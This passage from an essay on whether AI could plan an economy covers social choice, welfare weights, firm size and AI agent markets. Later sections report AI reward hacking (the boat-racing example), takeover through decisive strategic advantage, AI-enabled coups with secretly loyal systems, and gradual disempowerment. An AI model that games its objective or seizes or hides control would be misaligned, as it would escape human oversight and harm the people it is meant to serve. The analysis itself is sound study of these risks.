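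The Walkman is also a famous success, and markets produce many failures. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, report that around 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived for five years. They argue that markets have done better than central planning because unprofitable firms shut down, which corrects waste quickly. An AI planner would need its own way to detect and stop failures, and a soft budget constraint would make them difficult to stop.

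### Could a planner run the experiments itself?

A planner could try fifty versions of a music player in fifty cities and compare the results. Rival firms keep their failures secret, so they often repeat each other's, while the planner could share every result immediately. For products that are cheap to test on a small scale, this seems to me a good answer to Hayek.

The harder part is deciding which ideas deserve a trial. Suppose a good idea looks so strange that any one investor has only a 10% chance of seeing its promise. If 20 investors judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 88%. A single planner would back it 10% of the time, and asking 20 copies of the same AI may not raise that. The 20 investors will also back many bad ideas that look equally strange. A planner could get a similar variety, and so restore part of what the market did, by giving separate budgets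 to AI systems that differ in their training and methods and letting each spend its money without central approval.

The planner might instead simulate the rivals and save the cost of real trials. Martinelli objects in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planning software only searches for the best way to reach goals someone has already given it. He compares it to a chess program, which can choose its moves but can't decide to do something other than win. He believes that only individual humans can set new goals in an economy, as entrepreneurs do. He concludes that central planning is impossible in principle, no matter what AI the planner uses.

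His conclusion depends on his assumption, in a footnote, that AI with general human abilities is impossible. Anyone who expects a superintelligence will reject that assumption. Another problem is that new products don't require new goals. Morita could have just wanted to sell more tape players, and chess programs built only to win have found strategies that surprised grandmasters.

A better form of the objection is that a simulation contains only the possibilities its maker put in. This hardly matters in chess, because the programmer can put in all the rules and every surprising strategy follows from them, but nobody has the complete rules for how people will react to a new product. A simulated shopper based on the sales of 1978 might treat a tape player that can't record as a worse tape recorder, and running the simulation more times wouldn't correct the error. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the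 Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* makes the similar point that there may be no data on a new product.

Simulated rivals can therefore help a planner work out the consequences of what it already knows, such as whether a new vat would fit through the dairy door or how a price cut might spread. To learn whether people will enjoy walking around with headphones on, the planner has to make some portable music players and offer them to people who are free to refuse. Entrepreneurs have no data on new products either, and they find out the same way.

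Real trials also need a standard of success. A private firm can use profit, but a planner that has replaced markets needs another measure. Gmeiner and Harper propose that an AI can plan an economy if it creates incentives indistinguishable from those created by market prices. They acknowledge that a planned economy would have no market to compare itself with, so judging its success would become a political matter. If the fifty trial cities reported that people with a Walkman took longer walks and talked less on the bus, the planner would still have to decide whether that was a reason to make more of them.

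## What should the plan aim at, and who decides?

A planner can't look up whether longer walks make up for less conversation on the bus. Someone has to decide how much each counts. Those weights form the objective function, and a plan is optimal only relative to that function.

The tank workshop shows how much the best plan depends on the weights. When large tanks were worth 5 and small ones 3, the best plan was 50 of each. If the weight on large tanks rises to 7 and nothing else changes, that plan scores 7 × 50 + 3 × 50 = 500, but 75 large tanks and no small ones score 525. The steel then runs out before the labour does, so the shadow price of labour falls from 1 to zero. If commercial dairies buy the large tanks and family farms the small ones, the new plan leaves the family farms with none, even though the computer calculated both plans correctly.

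Small disagreements about the weights often don't matter. Making 50 of each is the best plan as long as a large tank counts for between 3 and 6, so people who say 4 and people who say 5 would choose the same plan. But raising the weight from 5.9 to 6.1 changes the whole plan.

Sarah Skwire, writing for Econlib in 2019, quotes Cockshott and Cottrell's idea that computers could "perform global optimizations on the whole economy". A reader replied, "Optimize for what?" Another asked what would entitle planners to pursue anything other than what individuals want.

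### Combining what people want

The plan could aim at what people want, but it would then need a rule for combining their preferences. Cosmos Institute quotes the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that AI can embody "the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans". An AI that knew everyone's preferences would still need that rule.

Suppose a region can afford one new project, and three residents rank the options like this:

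| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dairy | bridge | clinic |
| Ben | bridge | clinic | dairy |
| Chloe | clinic | dairy | bridge |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose whether their region builds a dairy, a bridge or a clinic. Ana and Chloe prefer the dairy to the bridge, Ana and Ben prefer the bridge to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the dairy. Whatever the region builds, a majority would rather have something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the first vote is between the dairy and the bridge, and the winner is then put against the clinic, the clinic wins. If the first vote is between the bridge and the clinic, the dairy wins. An AI that set the order could get any of the three projects chosen without falsifying a vote.

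In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
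- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Giving points for each place avoids cycles but fails the last condition. Suppose voters rank four projects, with points running from 4 for first place down to 1 for last. Ana ranks them dairy, bridge, clinic, school, while Ben and Chloe both rank them bridge, dairy, clinic, school. The bridge gets 11 points and the dairy 10. If Ana moves the bridge to the bottom of her list, it drops to 9 and the dairy wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the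 two is better. So Ana has a reason to lie, as the workshop manager did. Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed the method in the 18th century, reportedly answered this criticism by saying that he had designed it for honest people.

The theorem covers every possible rule, so even a superintelligence would have to drop one of the conditions. The easiest to drop is the first, since people's rankings are sometimes similar enough for majority voting to work. Suppose the options lie on a single scale, such as how much to spend on research, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Then majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins.

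This helps little when the plan decides who gets what. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) notes that majority voting tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people care only about their own share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe divide 90 litres of milk, starting from equal shares of 30. Ana and Ben would vote to take 45 each. Ana and Chloe would then vote to give Ana 65 and Chloe 25. Ben and Chloe would then vote to return to equal shares, because both would gain.

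### Comparing people's welfare

Rankings also leave out how much each outcome matters to each person. The clinic might save Chloe's life, while Ana might only slightly prefer the dairy. Arrow excluded such comparisons between people because most economists of his time thought them unscientific. Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

Sen showed that comparing people's welfare removes Arrow's impossibility. Even a comparison without amounts is enough, such as that Chloe is worse off without a clinic than Ana is without a dairy. Measuring how strongly each person feels on their own scale is not enough, because the scales have no common unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also consider comparisons between people the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

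The comparisons can be rough. In Sen's example, the emperor Nero's enjoyment of the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans. We can judge that without an exact scale, just as the tank planner doesn't need to know whether a large tank counts for 4 or 5.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi went further and argued for one particular objective. Suppose that everyone, including the planner, chooses between gambles by averaging the value of the possible outcomes. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then the planner's objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Sen also questioned whether the utilities that economists infer from how people gamble measure welfare at all.

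Once comparisons are allowed, many rules become possible, and someone has to choose among them even if the planner knows everything about the people involved. Suppose Ana and Chloe share 100 litres of milk. Ana gets 2√x units of welfare from x litres, and Chloe, whose illness halves the benefit, gets √x. Giving Ana 80 litres and Chloe 20 produces the largest total. Sen criticises utilitarianism for this kind of result, in which a person receives less because of a disability. A rule that puts the worse-off person first would give Chloe 80 litres and Ana 20, which makes them equally well off but lowers the total from 22.4 to 17.9.

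According to Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, workable rules must ignore a range of distributional issues even when planners can compare both how well off people are and how much they gain.

Welfare is also hard to measure. Sen points out that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and enjoy small things. A planner that judged welfare from faces and voices might conclude that they needed nothing. Sen would rather judge people's situation by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. That avoids the problem of low expectations, but someone then has to decide which capabilities count and how much weight each gets.

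### What markets maximise

Markets can produce the same results as a planner pursuing an objective, even though no planner chooses one. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare.

For example, suppose Ana has 900 dollars and Ben has 100, and there are 100 litres of milk and 100 loaves of bread for sale. With m litres and b loaves, their welfare is

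Ana: ¼ log m + ¾ log b

Ben: ¾ log m + ¼ log b.

People with logarithmic welfare like this spend a fixed share of their money on each good. Ana spends a quarter of hers on milk, or 225 dollars, and Ben spends three quarters of his, or 75 dollars. Together they spend 300 dollars on 100 litres, so the price is 3 dollars a litre. Ana gets 75 litres and Ben gets 25.

A planner who multiplied Ana's welfare by 900 and Ben's by 100 would divide the milk in the same way. At the best division, an extra litre must add the same weighted welfare whoever gets it. It adds 900 × ¼ ÷ 75 = 3 for Ana and 100 × ¾ ÷ 25 = 3 for Ben, and 3 is also the market price. If the planner weighted their welfare equally, Ana would get 25 litres and Ben 75.

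In general, each person's weight is 1 divided by the welfare that an extra dollar would bring them. If welfare is logarithmic in wealth, the weight is proportional to wealth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* observes that the people with the least need therefore get the greatest weight. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls this principle "one dollar one vote", rather than one person one vote.

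Nobody in the market intends this, and the result holds only under ideal conditions, with no pollution and no dominant firms. But it means that someone who claims a plan would do better than the market may be comparing two objectives. A planner who counted Ana and Ben equally would beat the market by that standard without better information or a faster computer.

### Redistribute first, then trade

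People who dislike the market's weights can change them by redistributing money, without abolishing the market. Suppose the government moves 400 dollars from Ana to Ben, so that each has 500. Ana now spends 125 dollars on milk and Ben spends 375. The price rises to 5 dollars a litre, so Ana gets 25 litres and Ben gets 75. This is the same allocation as the plan with equal weights, reached without the government allocating any milk.

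The second welfare theorem generalises this example. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under the theorem's conditions, a competitive market can reach any such allocation once the government has suitably redistributed wealth. *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare* (Murakami and Nagahisa, 2025) connects markets with equal incomes to leximin, a fairness rule that puts the worst-off first.

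The theorem's conditions are demanding. When a plan needs large indivisible investments, like the workshop's steel mould, there may be no set of prices that supports the best plan. The transfers also mustn't depend on anything people can change. If Ana knows that the government will take 400 dollars because she earned 900, she may earn less. So the theorem shows that choosing a fairer aim isn't by itself an argument for central planning, but it doesn't show that governments can redistribute without any loss of efficiency.

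Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether the theorem would still hold if the economy included superintelligent AI systems, including some whose welfare might count. The usual proof would then need seven conditions. One is a version of the old requirement about indivisible investments, and most of the others concern what the theorem takes for granted about people.

The first difficulty is knowing what such a system wants. An AI might choose more computing power over more storage when one office asks and the reverse when another does, with no single ranking behind both choices. Someone then has to set a rule for which ranking counts. Wants could also change. If an AI persuades Ben to prefer bread after he receives his 400 dollars but before he shops, the market no longer leads to the allocation that the transfer was meant to achieve.

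AI systems could also rewrite or copy themselves. Suppose the government divides 1,000 dollars equally among Ana, Ben and one AI system, so each gets about 333. If the AI first makes seven copies of itself and all of them count, there are ten claimants, and Ana and Ben get 100 each. The government therefore needs rules about copying and about which systems count. Perrier adds that the law would have to protect any rights that no amount of goods could replace, and that the authorities would need a way to check that the outcome is the intended one.

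Perrier's conditions are necessary only for the standard proof, as the paper acknowledges, so a market might reach the desired allocation in some other way. The paper gives reasons to expect AI systems with such unstable wants, but no direct evidence of them. If AI systems are only tools, the ordinary theorem still applies. People also change their minds, and advertisers have long tried to influence what they want. Most importantly, a central planner would face the same problem, because if an AI's wants depend on who is asking, the planner has to decide which of them to serve.

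### Who counts on a whole planet?

A planetary planner has to decide how much weight to give people in different countries, a question a national planner can avoid by leaving foreigners out. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does 50 times as much for someone who lives on 1,000 dollars a year as for someone who lives on 50,000. If everyone counted equally and output stayed the same, the best plan would give each person the world average, about 14,000 dollars a year at market exchange rates, compared with US output of more than 80,000 dollars per head. Equal incomes would reduce output, because people would have less reason to work, but even a much milder plan would take a lot of income from rich countries.

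Climate economists have already faced this problem in models that divide the world into regions. With equal weights, the optimal policy in these models includes large transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Some modellers have avoided this by using Negishi weights, which count a rich region's welfare more heavily, so that the transfers are no longer optimal.

Future people have no money or votes, so how much their welfare counts in the plan depends entirely on people alive now. If the planner discounts future welfare by 2% a year, a benefit a century from now counts about a seventh as much as the same benefit today. At 0.1% a year, it counts about nine tenths as much. A long-term plan also affects how many people will ever live, while Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of people. Ten billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a higher average welfare than 30 billion with a welfare of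 4 each, but a lower total. An instruction to maximise welfare would therefore have to specify whether it meant the average or the total.

Animals' welfare counts in a market only as far as people will pay for it. A plan could require a minimum area of pasture for every cow. Like a cap on emissions, this requirement would have a shadow price, here the milk that people give up. Or the plan could include the cows' welfare in its objective, which would mean weighing a cow's welfare against a person's.

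Perrier (2026), an earlier paper on the first welfare theorem with the same main title, *Post-AGI Economies*, distinguishes four roles for AI systems. A tool has no welfare, and a delegate only chooses on someone else's behalf. An agent counts because it makes its own economic decisions. A welfare subject, which could be an animal as well as a machine, counts for moral reasons, such as being able to feel. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI has welfare. But the classification has to come before the plan, because an allocation that is efficient under one classification may be wasteful under another. An AI planner that might itself count would have a stake in how AI systems are classified.

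Skwire discusses one answer to who should make these choices, a scheme by Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel in which neighbourhood councils send their views up through at least four higher levels. She expects the people with the most time for meetings, or the loudest voices, to end up in charge. One reader replied that legislatures and large companies already work through layers of committees. He suggested using committees for public goods and markets for goods where variety matters. That division would spare a planner many of these choices, but it wouldn't help with the interests of future people or cows, who can't attend meetings or buy things.

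### When the measure replaces the aim

Even if everyone agreed on an aim, the planner would need something it could measure. Suppose a parliament wants healthier children and tells the planner to maximise how much milk they drink at school. An ordinary planner would deliver more milk, but a very capable one might discover that children drink the most milk if the school turns off the water taps, even though that wouldn't make them healthier.

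Perrier's earlier paper describes such gaps as the difference between a delegate's objective and the welfare of the person it serves. In a chain of delegates, each link can add to the gap. For example, a household's shopping agent may misunderstand the household slightly, and the city's system may then misunderstand the agent.

AI researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI described a system it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

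A more powerful planner can make the problem worse because it searches more widely. Suppose a measure is reliable for almost every plan, but one plan in a million is harmful and still gets the top score. A planner that considers 100 plans at random has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. One that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it for its score.

The planner could use several measures at once, ask people before doing anything unusual and let them change the objective afterwards. These precautions should catch mistakes like the one with the water taps. They are less reliable against harm that people notice only years later, and they reduce the speed that made an AI planner attractive. They also require people to keep enough power to overrule the planner.

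### Paying for results

Markets rely on imperfect measures too. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose proposal Cosmos Institute summarises, argue that people usually pay for hours, subscriptions or attention, although they want results. Checking results for millions of customers would cost too much, and large suppliers can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

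They propose AI intermediaries that people could join voluntarily. Each would bargain for a large group of customers, judge how much a product had helped them and pay the supplier accordingly, so prices would remain but would depend on the benefits delivered. For example, a language app now earns the same subscription fee whether or not its users learn anything. An intermediary with 100,000 members could instead agree to pay the app 60 dollars for each member who became able to hold a conversation.

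Cosmos Institute considers this much more sophisticated than central planning but objects that everything depends on how the AI judges a benefit. A user might say roughly what a good life means to them, but the system would have to turn this into criteria it could check, which would be a second approximation. Cosmos Institute argues that competition among intermediaries wouldn't solve this, because users would have to choose between rival theories of their own good, built into systems they couldn't design.

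The objection is stronger for some products than for others. An examiner can test whether someone speaks Spanish, but it is much harder to tell whether a dating service or a social network has improved someone's life. People also already choose between rival ideas of their own good when they pick a school or a therapist. A more practical worry is that suppliers, with help from capable AI, would aim at the intermediary's test, as the racing boat aimed at points. Nobody could leave a single planetary plan, but members could leave a poor intermediary if they noticed that its test was wrong. Cosmos Institute expects that most people would never check.

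## Would there be one planner or many?

AI might lead to a single planetary planner whether or not that planner served people well. Economists have studied a small version of this problem since the 1930s, because every company plans its own operations and could, in principle, grow until it had absorbed its suppliers and rivals.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that although economists said prices direct resources, a worker who moves between departments usually does so because a manager told him to. He asked why anyone needs managers if prices work as well as economists say.

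His answer was that using prices has a cost, because buyers have to find out the prices, then negotiate and sign a contract for each exchange. A dairy could hire a tanker driver under a new contract every morning, but it is cheaper to employ her under one contract in which she agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. The single contract also lets the dairy settle the details later, which helps when it can't forecast which farms will have milk next month.

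Giving instructions also has costs. AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, a summary of Coase's article, mentions rising overheads and more mistakes by overwhelmed managers. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as making it on the market.

Suppose arranging any job on the market costs a dairy 100 dollars on top of the price of the work. Organising jobs inside the dairy costs 2 dollars for the first, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on, because each extra job gives the managers more to keep track of. The 50th job costs 100 dollars, so the dairy does 50 jobs itself and buys in the rest. If AI makes internal organisation ten times cheaper, the dairy does 500 jobs itself. If AI makes market dealings ten times cheaper instead, it does five. If AI does both, it still does 50.

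Cheap management alone would therefore not make a firm grow without limit. The cost of adding another job would have to stay below the cost of using the market, however large the firm became.

Coase also noted that the state imposes economic planning on industry, while firms arise voluntarily because they are more efficient. A firm that organises a job badly can buy it on the open market instead. A planetary planner would have no such market, and no outside prices to show that it had grown too big.

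### Firms that copy their managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company in which AI does all the work and management. He developed the essay with Erdil and Besiroglu.

In Coase's theory, managers' limited attention helps keep firms small. Patel thinks copying AI managers would remove this limit. The head of Google can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers. Each copy would pass on what it learned to a central model, which would absorb it and send out new copies. Patel expects the copies to share the company's aims rather than put their own careers first. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central model alone.

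A company that can do any job by making another copy of an AI has little reason to pay a supplier's mark-up. Patel therefore expects much larger firms, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do, but he doesn't think one firm will inevitably take over the economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market. He is only 25% sure his picture is roughly right.

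Copying AI managers addresses the rising cost of management, since a firm can add managers as fast as it adds work. But copies that share everything make the same mistakes, and giving them separate budgets and experience might lead them to compete with each other for resources.

### Markets with cheaper bargaining

The same technology could make outside suppliers easier to deal with. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, software that acts on behalf of a person or firm, will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, the costs Coase thought firms exist to avoid. An agent could request quotes from a hundred hauliers for tomorrow's milk round, compare their records and draw up a contract for the cost of some computing. Agents could also negotiate over a longer period than most people would. Shahidi and colleagues give the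 example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

Agents could also make better market designs practical, such as deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each worker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until every worker either has a place or has run out of employers to apply to. No worker and employer would then both rather have each other than the match they got. The method requires people to rank all their options, which few would do for thousands of employers, but an agent that could predict their preferences could do it for them.

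However, making dealings easier can create new problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers get so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Charging for such actions may help. Cloudflare, a private company that manages traffic for websites, now applies the principle behind Parson's Pigovian Max by letting website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

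Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to change what firms make and what they buy, which is a weaker claim than saying firms will shrink. They also leave superintelligence out of their analysis. In slides for a workshop on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) list among their assumptions that people will keep using markets.

So the size of firms depends on whether AI lowers the cost of trading in markets more than the cost of managing a firm. Firms may have an advantage because agents with different owners still have reasons to bluff, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies however fast they bargain. AI copies that really share one aim wouldn't have this problem. Markets have the advantage where independent suppliers know different things or have different ideas.

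### An economy of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people should design markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. They expect agents to trade throughout the human economy too quickly for people to supervise them. They propose a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the rest of the economy. The agents might have their own currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among them would do less damage outside. The authors worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading caused or worsened a sudden collapse in American share prices.

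They suggest sharing out scarce resources such as computing power through an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, which their agent uses to bid for what the user wants. The result counts as fair if nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, face the same prices and can buy any fraction of a good. Ana could have bought what Ben bought, so if she chose something else, she has no reason to envy him. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding poor ones, at least inside the sandbox.

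Equal budgets don't make the agents equally capable, though. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People without an agent would have no one to bid for them. Some institution would also have to issue the currency, register the agents and control the exchange rate. That would give it some of a planner's power even if it never allocated computing time.

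The authors prefer markets partly because they think collecting and acting on so many people's preferences could overwhelm any single coordinator. They also cite a model of traffic control in which planners who directly control most of the vehicles can't find a strategy that both suits every participant and withstands competition. Decentralised competition gives the best result in that model. The authors offer the model only as motivation, and one traffic model is weak evidence about whole economies.

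### Bostrom's singleton

Firms and agents both operate under governments that enforce contracts and can break up monopolies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has considered how AI might affect those governments, uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level and no rival can challenge it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

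In his 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggested that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He pointed to the historical shift from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies, and to better surveillance and communication, which make large territories easier to govern. A singleton could also end arms races and other contests that leave every side worse off.

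His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also argues that the first project to build a superintelligence might improve it fast enough to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world. Suppose two projects double their AI's capability at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If each doubling takes a year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If each doubling takes a week, it is 67 million times as capable. This assumes that progress doesn't slow down and that the second project can't copy or steal from the first.

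A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to take over the world. Bostrom replies that an AI might be less cautious than a government and have fewer internal disagreements.

A planetary plan needs something close to a singleton to enforce it, but such a world authority need not plan the economy. It could prevent wars and leave businesses to trade, just as most national governments have the final say over their territory and still rely on markets.

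### Why there might be many

Since a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson has argued against the idea that one project would suddenly take over. He thinks capability comes from many small improvements, that no team makes more than a small share of them, and that teams can buy, copy or reinvent what they lack. Farming and industry sped up growth enormously, but no village or factory used them to outgrow the rest of the world. Britain industrialised first and gained a huge empire, but several countries caught up within decades.

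In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. It doubles roughly every month and still has firms, cities and competition. If explosive growth is spread widely enough, it could therefore produce a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful AI systems, firms or states coexist and none controls the rest.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether superintelligence would be a single agent. Companies build AI to perform particular tasks, such as translating or designing chips. A collection of such services could eventually outperform people at every task, including AI research, without any one system pursuing a plan for the world. People could also use differently built systems to check each other, which would make collusion harder. But customers may well pay for a system that coordinates all the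 services so that they don't have to supervise them. The more decisions they leave to it, the more it would resemble the single agent that Drexler thinks is unnecessary.

In Hanson's examples, latecomers caught up after earlier breakthroughs. The result could be different this time because AI might design better AI, whereas a steam engine couldn't improve its own design. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly improvements spread compared with how quickly the leader makes new ones.

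### A tenth of a second

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away over the surface. A chip that runs at a billion cycles a second completes 100 million cycles in that time, and another 100 million before a reply arrives. A superintelligence couldn't cut the trip below 0.04 seconds, which is how long light would take at full speed through a straight tunnel through the Earth.

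One central computer therefore can't make every decision on the planet. If a dairy has to shut a valve within a hundredth of a second, a machine nearby must make that decision, just as a self-driving car must brake on its own. The centre's information would always be slightly old, and local machines would act on facts that hadn't reached it yet.

Signal delay restricts how a planner can be built much more than whether there can be a single one. A round trip of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for milk deliveries, since the planner could still exchange messages with its most distant dairy more than 400,000 times a day. Decisions that need a faster response could be left to local machines, which would still be carrying out a single plan if they all followed the centre's rules.

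Delay would become a bigger obstacle if industry moved into space. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, and one to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years. A distant AI that had to manage alone for that long would need broad powers, and it might use them to pursue aims of its own.

### Would states hand over control?

A planetary plan that counted everyone equally would cost rich countries a great deal, since average world income is far below theirs. They might join if the planner promised to leave nobody worse off, and it might be able to keep that promise if the plan raised output enough. But once a country had handed over its power stations, mines and police, it couldn't enforce the promise. It could keep the right to leave, as members of the European Union do, but then the planner wouldn't have final authority.

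A state might instead try to impose its planner by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would rather sabotage a project, for instance by attacking its data centres with malware, than let it gain control of the world. Sabotage would make a single planner harder to establish, but it works only if rivals notice the project in time, and it could start a war.

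A handover within one country would be easier, and in 2026 some economists in China were discussing something like it. In August, Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде* ("Communism on Open Source") relayed a report in *The Economist* about a Chinese debate on "AI communism". Under this idea, AI would run a planned economy in place of officials, monitoring purchases and stocks in real time and deciding how much of each good to make. Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI Communism") adds that some of the economists have links to state planning. Both Russian articles are second-hand, and neither describes a government decision. Vesti.ru also quotes Acemoglu as apparently supporting the idea's technical side, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay against it.

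The commentators Kommersant interviewed were doubtful. Kirill Pshinnik, co-founder of the online university Zerocoder, said that AI optimises whatever aim people give it, so the main question is who chooses the aim, the data and the measure of success. Anton Sviridenko of the Stolypin Institute for Economic Growth expects AI to serve the market economy if current trends continue.

In *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics*, Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, describes a different hope among a minority of Chinese economists. In Marxist theory, only human labour creates economic value, so if robots made everything, goods would lose their exchange value and people could take what they needed. These economists think China can automate that far because its state, unlike private capitalists, needn't fear falling profits. They think the state would then wither away. Their argument depends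 on abundance more than on better planning, so scarce land and energy are a problem for it. Varoufakis asks whether the state would wither away or a new elite would use AI to enrich itself.

The economist Zhou Tianyong, a former deputy director of research at the Communist Party's Central Party School, wants China to move towards markets. He published an essay on 3 September 2026, which appears in translation in the newsletter Sinification with an introduction by James Farquharson. Zhou argues that AI cuts costs by replacing workers, equipment and premises, and that these savings are other people's lost income. If a dairy saves a million dollars in wages, its former workers have a million less to spend, so demand falls unless AI creates at least as much new income elsewhere. He doubts that the owners of the technology would share their gains voluntarily. He proposes that the state ease its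 controls and let farmers and migrants trade their land and property.

Zhou also warns in a forthcoming book that, without the political will for reform, administrative planning "will inevitably make a strong comeback". He expects this because of who holds power in China, so by his reasoning planning could return even if computers don't improve.

Official policy has been concerned mainly with jobs. Farquharson (2026) reports in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that guidelines the State Council issued on 23 October urged local governments to be prudent about introducing AI in industries with many workers. Economists disagree about whether the state helps China develop AI. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* reports the view of Cheng Shi, chief economist at ICBC International, that the state's ability to coordinate capital is China's biggest advantage. Guo and Xu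 (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that China's economic governance causes weak demand and overcapacity, which will keep it from leading. This disagreement is about the state's role in developing AI and doesn't address whether an AI could plan the economy.

### Owners whom nobody can check

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, workers can strike and officials can leak documents. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work, so that a small group could seize power and keep it. They also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would appear to serve the public while obeying one person.

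A central planner would also give such a group control over people's livelihoods. If the planner allocated all paper, halls and computing power, its owners could silence a newspaper by denying it paper, without having to ban it. They could do this without falsifying the plan, by slightly lowering the weight on newspapers in the objective function.

Private ownership wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Vesti.ru warns that data could end up with the state or a few giant companies, either of which could suppress ambitious newcomers. Patel adds in a footnote that AI managers would know everything about their company while its shareholders knew roughly nothing, so even the legal owners might lose control of it.

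Courts, elections and independent inspectors could restrain a planner's owners if their decisions could still be enforced without the planner's help. That is more likely if the police, the power supply and the courts' own computers stay outside the plan, but the plan would then be incomplete.

### Losing influence without a planner

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to consider people's wishes.

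Each step could make sense for whoever took it. A dairy replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so. Wages then make up less of the economy, so governments rely more on taxing AI companies and have more reason to please them. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. A country that held back alone would risk falling behind the others.

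People might not notice for a long time, because they could be getting richer. If output grew tenfold while the share that households buy fell from 70% to 14%, households would still buy twice as much as before. The other 86% of output might go to AI-run companies that keep reinvesting their profits. If those companies later wanted farmland for data centres, they could outbid people for it.

People may be able to resist this pressure by owning shares in the AI companies, taxing them or reserving certain decisions for humans. Norway's government receives a large income from oil and gas, so it depends less on taxing wages, and the country is still a healthy democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its oil industry can't write laws or command an army.

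Competition drives much of this process, so having many AI systems instead of one wouldn't protect people from it. A singleton could halt the race by making everyone slow down together, but people would then depend on whoever controlled it. States could also agree on limits and monitor each other, which would keep power divided as long as none of them gained much by cheating.

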